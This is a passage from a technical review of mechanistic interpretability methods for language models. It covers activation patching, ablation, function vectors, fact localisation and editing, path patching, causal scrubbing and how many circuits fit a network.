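| Ablate one component | −1 + ½ | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three | −1 + ½ + ½ + ½ | +0.5 | Yes |

Any one of the three patches flips the answer, but no single ablation does. This looks just like self-repair, although no component has responded to a change in any other. Comparing noising with denoising would not reveal the cause, because their effects are identical in an additive network.

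The same calculation covers any replacement value $v$, which moves the score by $\beta_i\,[v - \alpha_i(\text{base})]$. In the terms of *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, patching takes a component in this example from a dose of 1 to a dose of −1, while zeroing takes it only to ⅓. The average of the base and source levels is a dose of 0, which would give a score of −0.25. A researcher can see how the conflicting results are related by setting the component to a series of values between the base and source levels. If the score follows a straight line, the patch and the ablation are two points on it. A bend or a jump indicates that later components respond nonlinearly. The values should stay between the base and source levels, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that the responses it measured levelled off outside that range.

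Khemais observed the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. Each prompt ends with a marker and a token. One marker means the token is the key itself, and the other means it is a scrambled key, which the network must unscramble before the lookup. Patching the output of the first MLP layer between the two kinds of prompt flipped the answer 85% of the time. But when Khemais ablated the weights feeding that output, the network still answered 57% of the affected prompts correctly. Nearly all its errors came from using the scrambled token as the key, so the ablation had damaged the unscrambling and left the lookup intact.

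In the median case, the patch moved the score by 1.043 times the full gap between the two runs. Khemais takes this overshooting as a sign of redundancy, but that does not follow from the additive formula. In the three-component example, which is redundant, each patch covers only a third of the gap. A patch can overshoot in an additive network only if some other difference between the prompts moves the score in the opposite direction.

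Ablation also removes the part of a component's contribution that is the same for both prompts, which patching leaves in place. In another of Khemais's networks, ablating one head made the network wrongly unscramble 93% of the plain keys, while it still handled scrambled keys well. Ablating the same layer's MLP as well reversed the error, so that the network handled plain keys almost perfectly but read 98% of the scrambled ones literally. Measurements suggest that this happened at least partly because the removed contributions had pushed the score in the same direction for both kinds of prompt.

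Real layers are not purely additive, because ablating a head changes the input to its own layer's MLP and therefore the MLP's output. Across 39 ablations in five trained networks, the additive formula predicted the answers less well as this kind of knock-on effect grew (rank correlation −0.83). The size of the effect can therefore be used to rank ablations by how far to trust the formula, but there is no established cut-off. A gap in effect size seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations, but it disappeared when Khemais tested the rest.

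### Wrong content and missing content

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use the difference between swapping and deleting to study what a component does. They replaced the output of each attention or MLP layer at the final token, once with its output from a similar prompt and once with zeros. They measured the damage from each as

$$ST = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y')^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

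where $Y$ is the logit difference before the intervention and $Y'$ is the logit difference after it. Their contrast, $\delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$, is positive when wrong content does more damage than no content. They interpret such a component as a channel for content. When the contrast is negative, they interpret the component as a substrate, something that later computation needs to be present, whatever its particular content.

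On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer ranked first of 24 layers by this contrast. It ranked 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based approximation to patching. In one example, the model correctly completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the layer's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

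The swap was 2.31 times as damaging as the deletion, with a contrast of 0.103. Part of that ratio is simple arithmetic. If a component's contribution varies around zero, a deletion removes the variation from one prompt, while a swap also brings in the variation from another. The average squared change is then twice as large. In Guo and colleagues' own model of the two tests,

$$ST_{\text{swap}} \approx \frac{C}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} \approx \frac{C + N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

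where $C$ measures the part of the contribution that varies between prompts and $N$ the part that stays constant. A positive contrast therefore means that the varying part outweighs the constant part, and does not require any special sensitivity to wrong content. The model also limits the ratio to 2, so the measured 2.31 must partly reflect something the model treats as small, such as nonlinear responses in later layers, or else chance.

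Li and Janson call the extra damage from wrong content "spoofing." They are right to treat it as a nuisance when testing whether the model needs a component, but it is the evidence for a claim about what information the component carries.

Guo and colleagues varied the source prompts to find out which information the first MLP layer carries. When source and base had different subjects and asked for different relations, the swap damage was 0.214. Using the same subject lowered it only to 0.172, but using the same relation lowered it to 0.081. The layer's output at the final token therefore carries more information about what the prompt asks, such as someone's citizenship, than about who it is about. The attention heads in layer 9 showed the reverse, and using the same subject lowered the damage from swapping their output from 0.067 to 0.014.

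Most of the effect of swapping the first MLP layer reached the answer through later layers. Holding the late attention and MLP layers at their clean outputs removed 82% of the variance the swap caused. This helps explain why the layer ranked low by direct contribution, which excludes effects that pass through later layers.

The contrast remained when Guo and colleagues replaced zeros with averages, though it shrank to 0.067. When they kept only the two layers that their method ranked highest and set the other 22 to zero, the model still got 70.0% of the facts right, compared with 57.4% when they kept the two that zero ablation ranked highest.

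The first MLP layer did not have a fixed role in these results. On the two-names task, its contrast was negative, and attention layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive contrasts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading component for factual recall was instead the first attention layer. The tests covered only the final token and one-word answers, so they do not show what these layers do at the subject's position.

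### Choosing the next experiment

Each pattern of disagreement has several possible explanations, and a further experiment can usually rule some of them out.

| What the tests show | Candidate explanations | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Noising breaks the behaviour, but denoising does not restore it | The component is one input of an AND; or later components cannot use its signal in the corrupted prompt | Denoise it together with its likely partners; repeat with a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one |
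| Denoising restores the behaviour, but noising does not break it | The component is one input of an OR; a backup takes over; or a later component that opposes it relaxes | Noise it together with the suspected alternatives; repeat with later components frozen at their clean outputs |
| Noising and denoising both have an effect, but of very different sizes | The component interacts with the rest of the network; or an average hides differences between prompts | Compute INT from the four runs, separately for each prompt |
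| Patching flips the answer, but zeroing or averaging does not | The contrast is large and the level is small; several components share the work; or wrong content disrupts later layers | Write in a series of values between base and source; ablate the group; patch from an unrelated prompt as a control |
| Zeroing breaks the behaviour, but patching does not | The component supplies something that both prompts share; or zero is far outside its normal range | Ablate with an average or an optimal constant; patch from a prompt that lacks the shared property |
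| Ablating a group costs more than the sum of its members' separate effects | The members overlap or back each other up; or one member does harm that depends on another | Measure each member again with the others already removed |
| Ablating a group costs less than the sum, or less than ablating part of it | The members form a chain; or some of them push towards the wrong answer once the others are gone | Ablate each part with the other intact, then with the other removed |

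## Testing whether an effect transfers

A transfer claim extends a measured effect to new prompts, which may reword the same task or involve another task, format or language. Researchers also often assume that the component where patching locates a behaviour is the best place to edit or steer that behaviour. This is a separate claim and needs its own test, because patching tests what the network already uses, while an edit adds new content.

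### Moving a computation between prompts

The basic transfer test is activation patching between two prompts that require different computations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head determines whether the model adds or subtracts. The source prompt could be "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" (answer 7:00), and the base prompt "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" (answer 3:00).

1. Choose pairs of prompts that share a template, items and answer format, and differ only in the computation they request.
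2. Patch the head's output from the source run into the base run at the chosen token positions.
3. Measure the change in the log-probability of the source's answer, and how often the model's top answer changes.
4. Repeat with the control sources below.

If the head carries the instruction to add, the patch should move the model's answer from 3:00 towards 7:00. Quirke uses four controls to detect other possible causes of this shift.

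| Control | What goes into the base run | False reading it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The head's state from another subtraction prompt, with different times | The patch moved the operation, when it really moved the general content of the source prompt |
| Same answer | The head's state from an addition prompt whose answer is also 3:00 | The patch moved the operation, when the effect depends on the answer or on a broad change of state |
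| Same prompt | The head's own state from the base prompt | The new content had an effect, when the patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | The new content had an effect, when any change that large would do the same |

Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if the patch changes the model's top-ranked answer more than the controls do. A small rise in log-probability shows that the patch influences the model, but not that the model has switched to another computation.

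The closely matched pair above can't show whether the patch carries the operation or the answer, because adding the base prompt's numbers gives 7:00, which is also the source's answer. A source with different numbers, such as "What time is it 1 hour after 9:00?", can distinguish the two. A patch that carries addition should still produce 7:00, while one that carries the answer should produce 10:00.

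### Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B

Quirke first looked for heads that seemed likely to carry a computation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other type of question was 0.486 nats. The leading head, L0H0, matters mostly while the model is reading the prompt. When Quirke zeroed only this head, restoring its normal output at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired 6%.

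Moving L0H0's state from addition prompts into subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, but the same-computation control raised it by 1.338. Without the control, the first increase would look like a successful transfer of addition. Moving all five heads raised the log-probability by 1.328, against 1.600 for the control. The patch from addition prompts also raised the scores of impossible and wrongly formatted answers. Quirke concludes that the head's state carries broad information about the source prompt. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, which can read only the token vectors, not the results of earlier computation.

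Number comparisons in Mistral-7B show why the same-answer control is needed. Moving the states of five heads from prompts that asked for the opposite comparison lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. But accuracy also fell, from 72.5% to 60.0%, when the source and base prompts had the same answer, so the first drop alone does not show that the heads transferred the opposite answer. Moving the states of other heads had almost no effect. In Mistral's date questions, restoring one head at prompt positions reversed all the damage from ablating it, yet moving its state to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001.

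Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five question types. No head or set of heads cleanly transferred a computation. Each question type had only 25 items and a fixed template.

A null result means little unless the test can detect a transferable state where one exists. Quirke therefore ran two positive controls:

- **A known task vector in Qwen.** Adding it to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task.
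- **Tiny transformers trained to add and subtract.** In one of three, a compact state at the token that signals the operation controlled the answer. Adding the average difference between the two operations' states raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control of the same size. The other two transformers did not form a strong state of this kind, so they could not test the method.

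Neither control matches the main experiment, which moved the output of attention heads in a large model against an explicit instruction. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the model lacks a transferable state. Such a state could also exist in MLP layers, in directions of the residual stream, or in untested groups of heads.

### Function vectors

The best-known positive case comes from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it can work out that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted a vector that carries the inferred task to other prompts:

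1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that give examples of task $t$. Call this average $\bar{a}_h^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task. Patch in each head's average and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.
3. Keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest average recovery over all tasks. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they kept 10 of the 448 heads.
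4. Add up these heads' averages to get the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

5. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The results below are averages over six tasks, such as giving opposites, capital cities and French translations. They include only the words that the model gets right when it sees ten correct examples.

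| Model | New prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | No examples, in 20 new templates | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples, in 20 new templates | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

This is good evidence that the vector carries a task rather than an answer, because the model receives the same vector for every query, and the vector alone cannot determine the right word for each. The choice of heads also matters. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole residual stream, accuracy without examples reached only 9.5%.

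The vector can even work against the wording of a prompt. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it. Quirke's attempts to override an instruction failed, and one reason may be that the head patches came from single prompts and carried over details specific to them. Averaging over many prompts keeps mainly what they share. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Quirke's task vector was also an average.

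### The limits of function vectors

Whether a function vector "transfers to new prompts" depends on how the prompts differ. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, including plain sentences, questions and function-like notation such as "antonym(X) =". Each vector was the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without examples. Nadaf moved vectors between every pair of a task's templates in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 4,032 directed pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% when the vector came from the same template and 74.4% when it came from another. Accuracy fell most on English-to-Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Vectors moved between different styles of template worked as well as those moved within a style.

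Cosine similarity between two templates' vectors was a poor substitute for the transfer test. After Nadaf accounted for the task, it explained at most a further 1.1% of the variance in transfer accuracy. Decoding the answer from the activations was no substitute either. On capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, but applying the model's output step to its intermediate layers put the right answer among the top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. A more flexible trained decoder recovered some of the information, so the answer was partly present in a form that the output step could not decode.

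Larger changes of format reduce transfer more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions for seven relations, such as antonym and cause-and-effect. A relation's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly at right angles to its function vector from multiple-choice prompts. They then looked for heads that represent a relation the same way in every format by ranking heads on how similar each head's outputs were across prompts that shared a relation. The top five heads in this ranking did not overlap with the top five by causal effect in any of the four models. They call the summed outputs of the format-independent heads concept vectors.

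They then tested both kinds of vector on English prompts that mixed two tasks, giving antonyms and translating into French. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the French translation a higher probability than the antonym "sweet", which got 2%. The table lists the tokens that gained the most probability from adding an antonym vector.

| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
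|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector encodes the relation along with the format it came from, while the concept vector encodes the relation with less of the format. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and activation patching did not identify the attention heads they come from, even when the patches crossed formats. Concept vectors seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but not to start one. Showing that a representation stays the same across settings therefore doesn't show that its effect transfers.

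The effect of cross-format patching also depended on its direction. Patching a single head from multiple-choice to English open-ended prompts raised the right answer's probability by at most 0.23, but patching in the other direction raised it by at most 0.02. A researcher who tests one direction therefore cannot assume the result holds in the other. The way a prompt specifies the task may matter too. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended the extraction procedure from example-based prompts to other kinds of task prompt, and Opiełka and colleagues cite it as finding that different prompting methods produce different causal representations of a task.

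A head's role can change between tasks as well. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads in three small Pythia models that inferred a rule from labelled pairs of numbers. Some heads ("writers") supported the right label, and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In the smallest model on one task, zeroing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both had almost no effect. These roles held when the rule changed to a similar one. On antonyms, however, zeroing one group of cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so those heads helped on that task.

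Despite the paper's title, Wang did not choose these heads with the standard function-vector procedure, so they may only partly overlap with the heads that procedure would select. The models also reached only 55% to 61% accuracy on the rule tasks, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. The result is a reason not to assume that a head's label on one task holds on another, but it does not show that the heads behind a working function vector oppose each other.

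### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often use causal tracing to locate a fact such as "Paris is located in France". Causal tracing is a form of denoising that corrupts the subject's tokens ("Paris") with random noise and measures the probability of the right answer. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its designers chose the layer using causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

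If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing locates that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME at each layer to insert a false answer. They scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

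$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

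These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2%. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to restore the right answer on the same noised input that tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

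They attribute this to the residual stream, which accumulates information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. A fact may be stored in some layers even though many others could have stored it. They conclude only that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that tracing is wrong. They also note that they tested short English factual prompts on two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

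Tracing is more useful for choosing a general region than an exact layer. Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of always predicting the next one, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Averaged over facts, both tracing and editing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The best layers for tracing and editing overlapped but were not identical, so they chose where to edit by measuring the edits directly.

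The location that tracing finds for an individual fact may change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16 when the prompt began "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but they show why a claim about where a model stores a fact needs to be tested with several phrasings.

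Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They used Alpaca-7B and questions that often attract false answers. Following an earlier method, they picked the 16 of 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at these heads worked much better than adding it at 16 random heads, which looks like strong evidence for the location. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning without any restriction on heads. Editing a single head was as effective for five of 24 heads drawn at random.

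The first comparison was misleading because the researchers had used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the direction to add. When a head separates true from false answers poorly, its direction is mostly noise. A fair test of location therefore also gives the control heads their best available edit. If a trained edit succeeds, it shows that a researcher can steer the model from that component, but it doesn't show that the unedited model uses the component for the same purpose.

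Locating a mechanism may still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to find the components that extract an answer and pass it to the output, and that edits are more robust when they target the earlier components that look the fact up. As evidence, it shows that edits based on tracing changed a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. The paper acknowledges that this comparison cannot evaluate its own method, which selects the lookup weights by definition. A direct test would compare how well the two kinds of edits hold up on new phrasings and against attempts to recover the old fact.

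### What a claim about new inputs needs

An intervention that changes behaviour on the tested prompts may have a different effect on others, as in the earlier example of refusal and new jailbreaks. According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers who want to generalise must state the estimand, the kinds of intervention the claim covers, and the conditions under which the result should carry over. Causal inference researchers call the problem of identifying these conditions transportability.

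- **Name the new inputs.** "Other prompts" is too vague when a function vector can survive a new template but not a move from multiple choice to open questions.
- **Vary one feature at a time.** If sentiment and topic always change together in the test prompts, no result on those prompts can show which of them a component tracks.
- **Fix the settings in advance.** Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength tried. This shows what a well-tuned vector can do, but probably overstates what a setting chosen beforehand would achieve.
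- **Repeat the controls in the new setting.** This includes a positive control, since a method that can supply a missing task may be unable to override a stated one.

Results can also vary widely between new settings of the same kind. Across the 20 new templates that Todd and colleagues tried, GPT-J's accuracy with the function vector and no examples had a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Because of this variation, a researcher who wants to know whether the effect transfers to a particular new template still has to test it on that template.

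## Testing how components are connected

Suppose ablation and patching have shown that components A and B both affect an output C. A may affect C directly, through B, or both. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two arrangements that can easily look alike under ordinary patching. In mediation, A affects C only through B. In amplification, A affects C directly, while B reads A's output and boosts or partly cancels A's effect on C.

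For example, suppose A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and B copies A. C equals 2B in the mediation network and A + B in the amplification network. The table gives the value of C in the clean run after each intervention.

| What the researcher noises | C under mediation | C under amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| Only the connection from A to B | 0 | 1 |
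| Only the connection from A to C | 2 | 1 |

Noising A has the same result in both networks because the corrupted value reaches everything downstream. Noising B also lowers C in both, and the drops differ in size here only because B has no input other than A. If B in the amplification network also passed on one unit from a fourth component, noising B would lower C by 2, and ordinary patching would give the same two drops as under mediation. Noising only the direct connection from A to C would still distinguish the networks, since it affects C only under amplification.

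### Path patching, step by step

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of its input alone. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the two-names circuit. To test the direct connection from A to C, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts separately and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A set to its corrupted value and B held at its clean value. Record what C computes.
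3. Run the clean prompt once more with C set to the recorded value, let everything after C respond, and measure the output.

If C is the output, the second step is enough. To test the connection from A to B instead, the researcher records B's value in the second step, then inserts it in the third and lets C change.

The meaning of "direct" depends on which components the researcher freezes. Wang and colleagues froze the other attention heads but let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" connection between two heads in their results may run through an MLP layer. Path patching doesn't remove interaction effects. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, attempts to remove them by changing the unit of analysis fail in predictable ways.

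### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to hypotheses about any number of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ appears four times on the right, once for each path through the network. The researcher can therefore give every path its own copy of the input:

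$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

If the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, replacing $x_3$ with the corrupted prompt won't change the result. To test a larger hypothesis, the researcher feeds the clean prompt to every path in the hypothesis and the corrupted prompt to all the others. The hypothesis scores 100% if those other paths make no difference on any example, and 0% if it does no better than the claim that none of the paths under study matter.

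Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction, a model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text, the model predicts "athan" after a later "N". In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there.

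An attention head has three inputs, and the account specifies where each comes from. The query determines what the current position looks for, the keys determine which positions match, and the values determine what the head copies. In the simplest version of the account, the induction head's queries and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come through the previous-token head.

In a two-layer transformer with no MLP layers, the standard account of induction heads explained only 28.2% of what the heads did. Letting information about a token also pass through first-layer heads at the same position raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing for matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens on which the patched model did worse, and concluded that one of the heads also tends to repeat any token that has already appeared.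 Adding the paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. The standard account identified real connections but left out others that explained much of what the heads did.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a hypothesis lists every path that contributes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three settle the outcome, so each of the ten hypotheses that list three voters would score 100%.

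### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests which paths matter, but not what information they carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests both. Researchers must hypothesize what each component represents, and their hypothesis implies that certain inputs are interchangeable at that component. The method swaps activations between those inputs and checks whether the network still performs as well.

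Take a network that reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the two results. A fourth component, C, and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. If this is right, two kinds of swap should do no harm:

- **Between equivalent inputs.** When the network is processing (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
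- **Of irrelevant information.** The researcher can replace C's activation with its activation on any other input, or change the second and third numbers that reach A.

Causal scrubbing performs as many permitted swaps as possible in the same run. It works backwards from the output. For each component in the hypothesis, it draws a random input that agrees with the original input on whatever the component is supposed to represent, then does the same for the components that feed into it. Anything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis gets its activation from a random input.

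If performance drops, at least one swap that should have been harmless under the hypothesis was harmful, so the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete for this dataset. If performance does not drop, the network's average performance on the dataset does not depend on the distinctions left out of the hypothesis. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

The test uses only the way a hypothesis groups the inputs, so it can't distinguish hypotheses that produce the same groups. In a dataset where the first number is always 1, 3, 6 or 8, the numbers greater than 3 are also the even numbers. The claim that component A detects numbers greater than 3 and the claim that it detects even numbers would therefore permit the same swaps and get the same score. Adding inputs whose first number is 5 would separate the two claims, because 5 is greater than 3 but odd.

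A vague hypothesis passes more easily than a specific one because it permits fewer swaps. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score. Opposite changes on different inputs can also cancel out in the average, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend measuring the change on each input before averaging. They describe path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing.

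### Closing one route, then opening only that route

To test whether an effect travels by a particular route, a researcher can block that route and leave the others open, then do the reverse. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a language model of 6.9 million parameters in which every route can be listed. Its modules communicate only through a shared workspace, which broadcasts the same message to all of them. The design follows global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to specialised processes that use it.

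In this model, one module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both modules. The first module might send the holder's name, which the location module then looks up in its own memory. Alternatively, its message might already contain the final answer, and the location module might only forward it. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 percentage points in four trained models, but both explanations predict a drop, so this result doesn't show which is correct.

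He and Wu therefore chose pairs of prompts for which the explanations predict different answers. In the base prompt, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the source prompt, the football is with Bill, who is in the kitchen. They copied the first module's message from the source run into the base run. The answer should be "room" if the location module doesn't use the message, "kitchen" if it forwards an answer, and "hospital" if it looks Bill up in its own memory. Across 2,048 cases, the share of answers consistent with memory lookup rose from 0.4% to 97.2%.

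The message could have produced this change by two routes. It affects the location module's queries, which select the records that the module retrieves, and it also feeds directly into the module's internal state. He and Wu tested the query route in two ways:

- **Restoration** keeps the transplanted message but puts back the queries from the unaltered base run. This closes the query route and leaves the direct one open. If the original answer returns, the query route is necessary for the change.
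- **Installation** keeps the original message but inserts the queries that the transplanted message had produced. This opens only the query route. If the answer matches that of the full transplant, the query route is sufficient for the change.

The table shows how often the model gave the "hospital" kind of answer under each combination.

| | Original queries | Altered queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.4% | 97.2% (installation) |
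| Transplanted message | 0.4% (restoration) | 97.2% (full transplant) |

Restoration brought back the original answer in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases, and installation reproduced the transplant's answer in the same number. These totals include 33 cases in which the transplant had changed nothing. Both tests succeeded in 2,013 of the other 2,015 cases.

Neither test would have been enough alone. If the two routes formed an AND arrangement, restoration would succeed but installation would fail. If they formed an OR arrangement, installation would succeed but restoration would fail.

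The controls suggest that the queries encode a person's identity and that the effect isn't due to a general disturbance. When the queries were changed randomly by the same amount as in restoration, 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect remained. When He and Wu installed queries from a run in which a third person held the football, the model gave that person's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention.

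In these four models, the first module can't read the location records, which makes forwarding less likely from the start. He and Wu also trained two models whose first module can read them, with the same architecture but different training data. An ordinary patch, for which forwarding and looking up predict the same answer, gave the same result in both models in every case. When the prompts made the three answers different, one model forwarded the answer in 511 of 512 cases and the other looked it up in all 512. Two models can therefore have the same connections and pass the same ablation and patching tests while dividing the work differently.

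The method can also detect a route the model could do without. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules. Zeroing the workspace reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, so judged by ablation alone, the workspace would have seemed hardly to matter. Yet transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matching size.

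The evidence from an ordinary transformer is more limited. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generate a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. When applied to the attention that reads the table, restoration and installation both succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that changed. He and Wu already knew where the name was and where the model would use it, which researchers rarely know when they study a new behaviour. The result shows how the transplanted content acted, but the same information may also travel by other routes through the residual stream.

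### How many circuits fit one network

Many explanations can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Of all the possible subnetworks, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run by themselves. Each of these circuits had an average of 535.8 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit its activations, or about 45,500 in total.

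Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 ways to match these two algorithms to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

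As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

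The circuit counts partly reflect a lenient criterion. A subnetwork qualifies if it gives the right answers by itself, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Two circuits that differ by one dispensable connection also count separately. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they include two different algorithms and passed a test that intervenes on the full network.

The different circuits that Makou and colleagues found on the copying task seem to reflect a single mechanism. When they searched three times with fresh words of similar frequency, only 21% to 27% of the connections in their largest model appeared in all three searches, but the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test prompts. Connections that the search selected for only one frequency group helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own.

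By contrast, in the small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The overlap between circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules, where 1 means identical circuits.

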